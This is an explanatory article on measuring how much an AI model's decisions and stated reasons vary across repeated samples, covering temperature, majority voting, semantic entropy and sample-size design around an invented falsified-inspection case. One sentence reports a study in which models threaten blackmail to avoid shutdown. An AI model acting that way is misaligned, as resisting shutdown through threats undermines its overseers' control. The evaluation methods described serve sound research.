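# Variation in stated reasons across repeated reasoning samples as a measure of an AI model's stability

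## What is being sampled and what it is meant to predict

A large language model given the same problem twice will usually answer in different words, and it may also give different reasons or reach a different decision. This happens because chance can enter at every word it writes. To measure the variation, an evaluator runs the model many times on one situation and compares the reasoning it writes out on each run. The evaluator treats wide disagreement as a sign that the model's judgement is unstable. A few dozen short runs might predict inconsistency that would otherwise appear only over a long stretch of use.

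### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the pick to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token. More probable tokens have longer pieces, so the dart is more likely to hit them, but it can land on any piece.

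Temperature, written $T$, resizes the pieces before the throw. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature lengthens the pieces that were already long, and a high one evens them out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a customer-service agent with four possible next moves, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

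| Next move | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The columns differ only in temperature. At 0.5 the agent turns the customer down about once in a thousand runs, and at 2.0 about once in thirteen. Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before sampling, usually with top-k or top-p sampling, so some outputs that would have been rare become impossible.

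Commercial services often return different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the decoder normally takes the top-scoring token every time. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the server processes each request in a batch with other people's requests, and the size of the batch can change how the arithmetic rounds. When two tokens nearly tie, a tiny change in score can flip the choice, and the rest of the text follows from the new token.

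### One prompt, many traces

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers or acts. The trace is sampled one token at a time, like everything else the model writes. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so an early difference affects what follows. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* shows that if implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the probability at each step, a 500-token passage will almost certainly contain at least one.

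A prompt therefore fixes a distribution of traces, and any single trace is one draw from it. The probability that the model reaches conclusion $a$ on prompt $x$ is the total probability of all the traces $r$ that end there:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r \to a} P(r \mid x)$$

That sum has too many terms to compute directly, since even twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about $10^{94}$ sequences. An evaluator can instead resample, which means running the prompt repeatedly and counting the results.

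Take an invented case. An engineering firm has given an AI assistant access to its inspection files and its email. The assistant finds that a colleague, a technician on the same team, signed off a pressure test on a boiler valve, while the equipment log shows that nobody ran the test. The prompt tells the assistant to decide what to do. An evaluator runs the prompt 20 times, each time from a blank start, and gets these results:

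| Conclusion | Traces | Main reason in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the safety office | 9 | The valve may fail and injure someone |
| Report to the safety office | 5 | Company rules require a report |
| Report to the safety office | 2 | The assistant could share the blame later |
| Speak to the technician first | 3 | There may be an innocent explanation |
| Leave the record alone | 1 | A report would betray a teammate |

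Someone who read only one of the 20 traces would most likely have found a sensible argument for reporting, but could not have told whether the model reports in 55 percent of runs or in 99 percent. If they had read only the trace about betrayal, they would have concluded that the model covers up for its friends.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) criticize most existing work on interpreting reasoning models for looking at only one trace per prompt. Their clearest numbers come from a hiring task in which they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a job candidate. They ran each prompt 100 times and found eight prompts on which the rate of "yes" averaged 46.3 percent. On such prompts, two traces may well contain reasoning for opposite answers. Macar and colleagues chose those eight prompts because the answers varied, so the 46.3 percent figure doesn't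 show how common such variation is across prompts.

Other tasks give steadier results. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition. The most common answer appeared in a median of 63 to 84 percent of the runs, depending on the question. A single reply is therefore a fair guess at a model's most common verdict, but it doesn't show how often the model gives that verdict, which is the quantity at issue here.

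### Conclusions, reasons and values

The traces in the valve case can differ in their conclusions, reasons and values, and any one of these can change while the other two stay the same. The conclusion is the action or verdict in which the trace ends. The reasons are claims about the case that count for or against an action, such as the claim that the valve may fail. The values are the general goods to which those reasons appeal, such as safety, honesty and loyalty. Reasons and values together make up the trace's rationale.

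The 16 traces that end in a report reach the same conclusion for different reasons, namely injury, company rules or blame. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) measured the same pattern in models that check whether workplace documents follow instructions. Repeated runs agreed on the verdict more than 99 percent of the time. Shergadwala also grouped the written justifications by content and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. For instructions about word counts, that share fell as low as 19 percent because the model gave different counts for the same verdict. For instructions about tone and style, it ranged from 35 to 83 percent. These were short justifications in a structured reply rather than full traces, and the grouping was strict enough that some paraphrases may have landed in separate groups. The differing word counts are harder to attribute to paraphrase, since counts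 of 155 and 156 cannot both be right.

A model's conclusion can also change while its stated reasons stay nearly the same. Two traces about the valve might list the same danger, the same rule and the same clean work history, and differ only in the last sentence. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, collected 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to one factual question. On a scale where 1 means the same content, the reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that agreed and 0.140 for responses to unrelated questions. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about a Japanese astronomer, then partly accepted a document's claim that he was a politician in one response and rejected it in the other. However, the two responses in each pair came from differently worded instructions,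 so this was not resampling, and GPT-4o was an exception whose reasoning did change with its answer. This kind of similarity score also mostly reflects topic, and can miss the one clause that decided the answer.

The values behind a decision can vary even when the conclusion and the stated reason stay the same. Two traces may both conclude that the technician should be reported because the record is false, one based on concern for the people near the boiler and the other on respect for honest records. The published study closest to the valve case is *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which gave six models 1,296 prompts about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, a colleague, a friend or a relative. Each reply contained a yes or no on reporting and a written reason, and a word list assigned terms in the reason to values such as fairness, loyalty and care. The average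 reason contained about five such terms, so adding or removing one can change a value's share by about twenty percentage points. The study ran each prompt three times and used the mean, which suits its questions about severity and closeness but removes the variation between runs.

### Dispersion, drift and two kinds of stability

Dispersion is how much independent samples differ when the input stays fixed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the opposite quantity, behavioural consistency, as the similarity of $N$ independent traces from identical context under some measure of distance $d$. The simplest measure of dispersion is then the average distance over all pairs:

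$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(\tau_i, \tau_j)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th trace. Let $d$ be 1 when two traces differ in conclusion and 0 when they agree. The 20 valve traces form 190 pairs, of which 67 disagree, so $D$ is 0.35. If $d$ compares main reasons instead, 140 pairs disagree and $D$ is 0.74. The traces are fairly uniform in their conclusions but quite scattered in their main reasons, so a figure for "variation" means little unless the reader knows which was compared.

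Drift is a change in the distribution of a model's behaviour during an interaction. *SPASM* (2026) measures it by asking a model the same probe question at set turns in a conversation and calculating the distance in meaning between each reply and the first. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compares the values a simulated person expresses in its first two conversations with those it expresses over its whole history. Dispersion can be mistaken for drift in such comparisons. Two replies sampled at the first turn already differ in meaning, so a difference between one early reply and one later reply is not evidence of drift until dispersion has been measured.

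The remaining two terms come from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two sittings of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two versions of a test that should measure the same thing. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) adapts both to language models. It measures sampling stability, which is how similar the results are across repeated runs of one prompt, and perturbation stability, which is how similar they are across rewordings and reorderings that should not matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes consistency from robustness.

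Mikaelson and colleagues offered each model a choice between a 50 percent chance of 20 units of play money and a sure amount from 5 to 15, with 50 runs at each amount. From these choices they estimated the sure amount the model valued as much as the gamble. Their score for sampling stability is the standard deviation of that estimate, so a higher score means a less stable model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.312, and the three other frontier models scored 0.034 or less. Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 "more stable", which reverses their scale. When they changed whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, Opus 5's estimate moved by 1.459 units and the other models' estimates did not move.

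Repeated sampling borrows the idea of test-retest reliability from psychometrics but leaves out the interval between tests. When people retake a test weeks later, similar scores show that a trait lasts. The Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire, has test-retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025). A model given the same prompt 20 times carries no memory from one run to the next, and nothing happens to it in between. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, and describes this as a fundamentally different property from human test-retest reliability. High sampling stability shows that the model's answer to this prompt is predictable today. It does not show that the answer is good, since an assistant that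 left the false record alone in all 20 runs would have a perfect score.

### From 20 short runs to a long deployment

Direct tests of long interactions are expensive. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, wanted to know whether coding assistants lose their trained manner over a working session. They gathered 57 real sessions from volunteers, with written consent and the removal of personal data. The session on which they compared 23 models ran to 1,242 turns and 9,643 separate agent steps, and they probed it at 12 points. In 17 of the 23 models the manner slipped by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3, relative to the same model after meaningless filler of equal length. Against that, 20 runs of the valve prompt are 20 calls to a model. (Finer-grained resampling costs more. Macar and colleagues drew 100 continuations from each sentence of a trace, and name the computing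 cost as their method's main limitation.)

To get from the cheap measurement to the expensive fact, an evaluator has to assume three things:

1. The variation in the coded reasons reflects real variation in the traces.
2. The traces bear on what the model does.
3. Dispersion now predicts inconsistency later.

Coding means giving each reason a category label, or reason code, so that traces can be compared. Coders make errors when they give one reason two labels because the wording changed, or put two different reasons under one label. In the valve case, a coder who separates "someone could be hurt" from "the valve is dangerous" will overstate the dispersion in reasons.

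Even if the stated reasons are coded perfectly, the codes describe only what the model wrote. Macar and colleagues found that, in a scenario where models threaten blackmail to avoid a shutdown, sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the blackmail followed. If the assistant would report the technician whatever it wrote about loyalty, an evaluator can't use variation in its remarks on loyalty to predict what it will do.

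The boldest assumption is that dispersion across samples predicts how easily a model's decision will change, though there is a sensible argument for it. Suppose a decision depends on the gap between two scores, as a choice between two tokens does at temperature 1. If a later remark shifts the gap by one unit, a model that reports in 50 percent of runs moves to 73 or 27 percent, while a model at 98 percent drops no lower than 95. High dispersion would then identify the decisions that a small influence could change. This calculation treats a whole chain of reasoning as one token and assumes that the influence is small.

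Long interactions may affect a model more than repeated sampling does, because the prompt keeps growing during a long deployment, whereas all 20 valve traces start from the same short prompt. Ding and colleagues found that the slip in manner was often present at the first point they measured, and that text from unrelated sessions produced a comparable slip. Samples taken from a blank start contain none of that text. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which hardly varied on the play-money gamble, was neutral about risk when the expected payoff was 10 dollars but would give up about 8 percent of the payoff for certainty when it was 10 million dollars. This is indirect evidence about drift, since it compares different stakes rather than different times, but no number of repeats of the small gamble would have revealed the change.

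## Drawing the samples and scoring agreement among conclusions

The 20 valve traces disagree about what the assistant should do, and the evaluator needs a number for how much they disagree. The usual starting point is a technique that its inventors designed for getting better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed running a model many times on one question and keeping its most common answer. They called this self-consistency, and it has three steps:

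1. Sample $k$ traces for the same question at a temperature above zero.
2. Extract the final answer from each trace and set the reasoning aside.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often, which is the mode.

If $a_i$ is the answer in trace $i$, the result of the vote is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the bracket equals 1 when trace $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 when it doesn't. Divided by $k$, the count for each answer estimates $P(a \mid x)$ from the previous section.

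Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the trace. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4 percent with a plain count of votes, 74.1 percent with weights adjusted for length, and 59.9 percent with unadjusted weights. A trace's raw probability shrinks with every token, so unadjusted weights favour short traces. Most later work uses the plain count, which is simpler and performed no worse.

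### Why the vote works, and for which models

Wang and colleagues assumed that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach many different answers. For example, a trace that drops a term and a trace that misreads the question will usually arrive at different wrong numbers. If wrong answers scatter this way, the right answer can win with a minority of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right in only 30 percent of its traces. Out of 40 traces, about 12 would give the right answer, and if the other 28 were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each would get about three votes.

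If 16 of those 28 traces make the same mistake, however, the majority vote gives the wrong answer, and extra samples only make that result more certain. According to the guide, accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this is true only for questions where the right answer is already the most common one.

The gains in 2022 were large. Wang and colleagues drew 40 traces per question, at temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and compared the vote with a single trace from greedy decoding, which takes the top-scoring token at every step:

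| Model and task | One greedy trace | Vote over 40 traces |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 code-davinci-002, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| UL2-20B, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| PaLM-540B, yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| UL2-20B, tracking a flipped coin | 50.4% | 50.5% |

The last row shows the limit of the method. When there are only two possible answers, all wrong samples give the same answer, so voting can't help a model that is right half the time.

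Voting across samples improves accuracy less with newer models. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) drew up to 15 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 98 to 99.6 percent, but this took about 15 times as many tokens. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 traces, or one question. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 traces, but Loo had a second model choose the answer instead of counting votes, which may explain the drop.

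A more informative study is Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training data and size as well, which makes it hard to tell what the reasoning itself does. Qwen3 is an open model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace from the same weights, so Althoubi could switch the reasoning on and off and change nothing else. He drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks, at two model sizes, and asked how often two wrong answers to one problem were the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, that chance is

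$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Five wrong answers that split three, one and one score 0.3, and five identical ones score 1. On MATH-500, the average score for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.379 without reasoning to 0.509 with it, and the average rose in all ten combinations of benchmark and model size. A model also fails on fewer problems when it reasons, and the rise might only reflect that those problems have one especially likely wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had failed at least twice, and agreement was again higher with reasoning in all nine combinations that had enough data.

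Voting should help less when wrong answers cluster, but this effect was hard to see in the overall results. Althoubi tested eight models on MATH-500, and voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had less room to improve, though, and both groups closed about a quarter of the gap between their single-sample accuracy and 100 percent. In the Qwen3 pairs, reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. Reasoning therefore left fewer errors for a vote to correct, but the remaining errors were more uniform. As a result, agreement among a reasoning model's traces is weaker evidence that they are right than the 2022 argument suggests.

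### Turning the vote into a score

Self-consistency throws away the size of the majority, which is the part an evaluator of stability wants. The agreement score keeps it:

$$A = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of traces that reach conclusion $a$. In the valve case, 16 of the 20 traces end with a decision to report the false record, so $A$ is 0.80. The score would be the same whether the other four all ended with a decision to speak to the technician or each ended with a different decision.

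Entropy takes the whole split into account. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another run might produce a different one. Ordinary entropy over the answers would treat every rewording as a new answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by meaning first. If $p(m)$ is the probability that the model's answer has meaning $m$, semantic entropy is

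$$SE = -\sum_m p(m)\,\ln p(m)$$

The simplest estimate puts each group's share of the samples in place of $p(m)$, although it tends to come out too low in small samples. For the valve case, the shares are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05:

$$-(0.80\ln 0.80 + 0.15\ln 0.15 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.61$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when every sample agrees, and its maximum for 20 samples is $\ln 20$, or about 3.00. If all 20 traces ended in differently worded sentences and the evaluator did not group them, the estimate would be about 3.00, as though the model had made a different decision each time.

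The agreement score and the entropy can rank the same sets of traces differently. The table adds the average pairwise disagreement $D$ from the previous section:

| Split of 20 conclusions | Agreement score $A$ | Pairwise disagreement $D$ | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 4 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 16, 3, 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 16, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 10, 10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

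An even split between two actions has lower entropy than a strong majority for one action with four different exceptions. Most people would call the even split less stable, and the agreement score matches that judgement. Entropy is more sensitive to the number of different actions the model might take, which matters if one of the exceptions is dangerous. Reporting both measures, along with the raw counts, has no downside.

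### Grouping answers by meaning

The method treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Asked where the Eiffel Tower is, a model might reply "It's Paris" or "The tower stands in Paris". These replies entail each other, so they share a group. "It's in France" goes in a separate group because it follows from both replies but entails neither.

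A classifier trained on such pairs can make the judgement, and so can a language model. The number of checks grows quickly because each pair of answers needs two, so 20 answers need 380. Farquhar and colleagues used ten generations per prompt. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, consider even ten too much computation for many uses. Their method starts with a prior belief about how probability divides among the possible meanings and updates it after every sample. It stops early on prompts where the entropy is already clear and takes more samples on the hard ones. They report the same quality of detection with 59 percent of the samples.

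The entailment rule can be too strict for decisions. Suppose that in two of the 16 reporting traces, the model also sends the technician a copy of the report. "Report and send a copy" entails "report", but not the reverse, so the rule puts those two traces in a separate group. The agreement score drops from 0.80 to 0.70 and the entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.91, although the copy may not matter to anyone at the firm. It is better to list the conclusions that count as different before looking at any traces. When the conclusion is an action, such as a message to a particular address, a short program can read it from the log without an entailment check.

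Another version of semantic entropy adds up the model's own probabilities for the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. This gets more information from each sample when answers are short and factual, but Althoubi's results are a reason to avoid it for reasoning models. The reasoning trace has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so a high probability mainly shows how strongly the trace pointed to that answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, high answer probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

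Entropy over the sampled answers predicted correctness much more reliably than entropy over the tokens of a single answer. Althoubi measured each signal by the chance that it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Entropy over eight sampled answers averaged between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model. Token entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks within one model.

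All these results concern questions with known answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for doctors, recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate because answers that disagree in meaning are more likely to be wrong. The valve question has no known answer, so an entropy of 0.61 shows only how much the assistant's decision varies across samples.

### Settings that change the score

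An agreement score depends on the model's settings, most directly on temperature. Suppose the valve decision came down to one choice between two tokens, and the assistant reported in 80 percent of runs at temperature 1. The temperature formula then gives 94 percent at temperature 0.5 and 67 percent at temperature 2. The effect on a real trace will differ because it contains thousands of choices, but two scores are still comparable only if the evaluator took them at the same temperature.

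Temperature zero is a poor choice for a test of stability. Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that greedy decoding returns one output however evenly the model's probabilities are spread. In a long trace, it can also lock in an early choice that most sampled traces would not have made. An assistant that was 55 percent likely to report and 45 percent likely to stay silent could report every time and get a perfect score.

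Runs can differ even at temperature zero because of the rounding effects in shared servers. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) compared the spread of benchmark scores over repeated runs at temperatures 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and found it about as wide at 0 as at 0.7. They conclude that token sampling alone can't explain the variation. They tested whole strategies for organizing a model's reasoning, some of which may include random steps of their own, so temperature could still have a larger effect on a single prompt like the valve case.

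The most useful temperature is the one at which people will use the model, which is often the provider's default. Some providers fix the temperature of their reasoning models, and defaults can change between versions. An evaluator should therefore record the temperature, any top-k or top-p limit, the exact model version and the date. Whether a setting has taken effect is also worth checking. Althoubi describes an earlier experiment by Utkarsh Bahuguna, who tried to switch a hosted model's reasoning on and off. The provider's service accepted the instruction but did not apply it, and the output was the same either way.

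**Prompted and native reasoning.** Wang and colleagues put up to eight worked examples before each question, and the model imitated their format in its traces. A reasoning model learns in training to write traces without examples. Scores from the two kinds of trace shouldn't be compared, since Althoubi found that reasoning mode alone changes how errors cluster. Messing recommends treating reasoning mode as a separate factor in the design, because it can alter what the test measures. The amount of reasoning may matter less. Potatmitis and colleagues varied the effort setting of three reasoning models over ten runs each and found no reliable change in quality or in run-to-run variation.

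**Independent calls.** Every formula so far assumes that the traces are independent. Requesting 20 decisions in a single reply breaks this assumption, because each decision can influence the ones after it. So does a memory feature that carries notes between sessions. A cache that returns stored text for a repeated prompt would produce 20 identical traces and a false score of 1.0.

Dependence makes a sample smaller than it looks. If the outcomes of any two runs have correlation $\rho$, then $k$ runs carry as much information about the model's rate of reporting as

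$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With a correlation of only 0.1, 20 runs are worth about seven.

The valve assistant can send email and edit files, and these changes can persist between runs. If the model sends a report in the first run, it may find that report in the outbox during the second and conclude that the matter is closed. Before each run, the evaluator has to restore the mailbox and inspection files to the same starting point and check that nothing remains from the previous run. Live tools can also return different results to each run. If a web search returns different pages on different days, the traces will vary as a result, and this will look like dispersion in the model. Using recorded tool results solves this for the first call. Once the traces diverge, they make different calls, and the evaluator needs a simulated environment that can respond to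 all of them.

**Summarized traces.** Some providers show only a summary of the trace, written by a second model. Evaluators can still score agreement among conclusions because the final action is visible. Agreement among reasons is harder to score. The summary omits parts of the trace, and the summarizer's output can vary from run to run, so two summaries may differ where the traces agree. An evaluator who has only summaries should describe any result about reasons as a result about summaries.

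Some traces run out of tokens before they reach a decision, and others end in a form that the extraction program can't read. Counting each of these as a new conclusion inflates the dispersion. One of Althoubi's models seemed to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options, until he excluded the replies that matched none of the options. Dropping these traces without reporting them is also risky, because a model may run out of tokens most often when the choice between two actions is close. A report should therefore include the number of traces without a readable conclusion next to the score.

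### How many samples

If the model reaches its usual conclusion with true probability $p$, the standard error of the observed share over $k$ independent samples is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

The table gives this for a true share of 0.80, along with the 95 percent interval an evaluator would report after observing exactly 80 percent. The intervals use Wilson's method, which keeps them between 0 and 1 even with few samples.

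| Samples $k$ | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. With ten samples, a score of 0.80 is compatible with a true share of one half or of nearly one. The 20 valve traces show little more than that the assistant usually reports. Comparing models takes even larger samples. To distinguish a true share of 0.80 from one of 0.70 on a single situation, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of success, an evaluator needs about 290 runs of each model.

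The agreement score also has an upward bias that the standard error doesn't capture, because the evaluator picks the most common conclusion after seeing the counts. A model that is evenly divided between two actions will score 0.62 on average with ten samples, and 0.54 with 100. To avoid this, the evaluator can name the conclusion in advance, or use half of the samples to find the most common conclusion and the other half to measure its share.

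ReasonBENCH shows how this kind of noise affects published comparisons. Potamitis and colleagues ran each configuration 30 times on six tasks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. They tested ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared 12 models using a plain prompt. On HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77 percent of head-to-head runs, and the best model did so in 88 percent. A researcher who ran each only once would therefore fail to see the better strategy ahead about a quarter of the time, and the better model about an eighth of the time.

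Self-consistency's scores varied more from run to run, relative to their average, than those of the other nine strategies, even though it uses a vote. Its average score was 0.23, compared with 0.28 for a single chain of thought. Some of the six tasks, such as the sonnets, have no short answer to count, which may explain part of the result.

The 30 runs brought the typical 95 percent interval for a configuration's score below two percentage points. That is much tighter than the interval for 30 valve traces, because each run in ReasonBENCH averages over a whole set of questions. An evaluator measuring the dispersion of one decision can't average across questions this way. Potatmitis and colleagues also warn that 30 runs can't support guarantees about extreme outcomes.

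### Situations, wordings and repeated samples

Twenty runs of one prompt describe one prompt. The evaluator presumably wants to know how the assistant handles falsified records in general, and the wording of the valve prompt is one of many that would have served. A nested design covers this with three levels. It has several situations, several paraphrases of each situation, and several samples from each paraphrase. Let $Y_{ijr}$ be 1 if sample $r$ from paraphrase $j$ of situation $i$ ends in a report, and 0 otherwise. Then

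$$Y_{ijr} = \mu + s_i + w_{ij} + e_{ijr}, \qquad \text{Var}(Y) = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2$$

The situation term $s_i$ is the tendency to report more in some cases than in others, which may be reasonable if some faults are more serious. The wording term $w_{ij}$ is the amount a paraphrase adds or takes away, and a large $\sigma_w^2$ means poor perturbation stability. The remainder $e_{ijr}$ is the variation when the evaluator reruns the identical prompt, and it corresponds to sampling stability.

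Many studies of prompt wording take only one sample per prompt, so they can't separate the effect of wording from sampling variation, and they mistake sampling variation for an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares taking one sample per prompt to a known error in experimental psychology, in which researchers treat the particular stimuli they happened to use as though no others were possible.

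An invented extension of the valve case shows how easily this happens. The evaluator writes five paraphrases, runs each 20 times, and gets 18, 16, 17, 13 and 16 reports. The shares range from 65 to 90 percent, but sampling alone could account for nearly all of that variation. The variance of the five shares is 0.0088, and sampling would produce about 0.0081 if all five paraphrases had the same effect. With one run per paraphrase, the evaluator might have seen a refusal to report only on the fourth paraphrase and blamed its wording.

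*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured wording effects on a much larger scale. Romanou and colleagues added typos, stray characters, irrelevant phrases and paraphrases to eight standard benchmarks, and checked that the changes kept the information needed to answer. A single kind of change altered the relative ranking of models in 63 percent of cases. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. The researchers ran each version once and acknowledge that this figure includes sampling noise and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

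The size of the drop also depended on the kind of change. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. A model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have tidied the language and made the questions easier. An evaluator who uses only machine-written paraphrases may therefore find more stability than real users would. If the prompt lists options, their order should vary too. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the apparent agreement came from samples favoring the same position in the list.

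With the variance split into levels, the evaluator can decide where to spend the calls. For one situation with $V$ paraphrases and $R$ samples from each, the variance of the estimated share is $\sigma_w^2/V + \sigma_e^2/(VR)$. Suppose the true average is 0.80 and that paraphrases shift it with a standard deviation of 0.10. A budget of 100 calls then gives:

| Paraphrases × samples | Standard error of the share |
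|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 0.107 |
| 5 × 20 | 0.059 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.045 |
| 100 × 1 | 0.040 |

Running one wording a hundred times is the worst choice if the aim is to describe the situation, and the 0.04 from the simple formula would badly understate the error. Running a hundred different wordings once each gives the best estimate of the average, but without repeats the evaluator can't separate variation due to sampling from variation due to wording. The two designs in the middle can be used both to estimate the average and to separate the two sources of variation.

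Messing uses a crossed design, in which every item appears under the same set of prompt variants. This suits a test where the cases share an instruction, such as "decide what to do and then act". The evaluator can reduce the error from the choice of instruction only by trying more instructions, not by adding cases. In Messing's safety and political examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53 to 70 percent too small. The largest source of variance in the safety example was the judge model, which accounted for 43.8 percent. A model that groups conclusions by meaning is also a judge, so a second model should regroup at least some of the traces.

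Messing's advice on repeated samples needs care here because he wants a precise average. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls for more questions and more wordings. Measuring dispersion, however, means estimating $\sigma_e^2$ itself for each situation, which requires repeats. It appears to vary a great deal between situations in Messing's data, where replicate noise in the safety ratings was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. An average over all situations would hide the few on which the model is undecided.

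### Paraphrases under greedy decoding

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, instead try to remove sampling noise altogether. They write $k$ paraphrases of a question, greedily decode one answer to each, and calculate the share of paraphrases that give the most common answer. This paraphrase consistency has the same formula as the agreement score, but each of the $k$ answers comes from a different wording. Any disagreement is therefore due to the wording, apart from rounding effects on the server.

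The method takes little compute and suits a system that will run at temperature zero, but it can understate or overstate how firmly a model holds to a decision. Suppose that greedy decoding always produces the more likely of two conclusions. If five paraphrases give reporting rates of 52, 49, 51, 48 and 53 percent, greedy decoding produces three reports and two refusals, for a score of 0.6, even though wording barely changes the rates. If the rates are 95, 55, 60, 90 and 70 percent, all five paraphrases produce a report and the score is 1.0. The nested design would show that wording has a large effect in that second case, and that sampling also has an effect.

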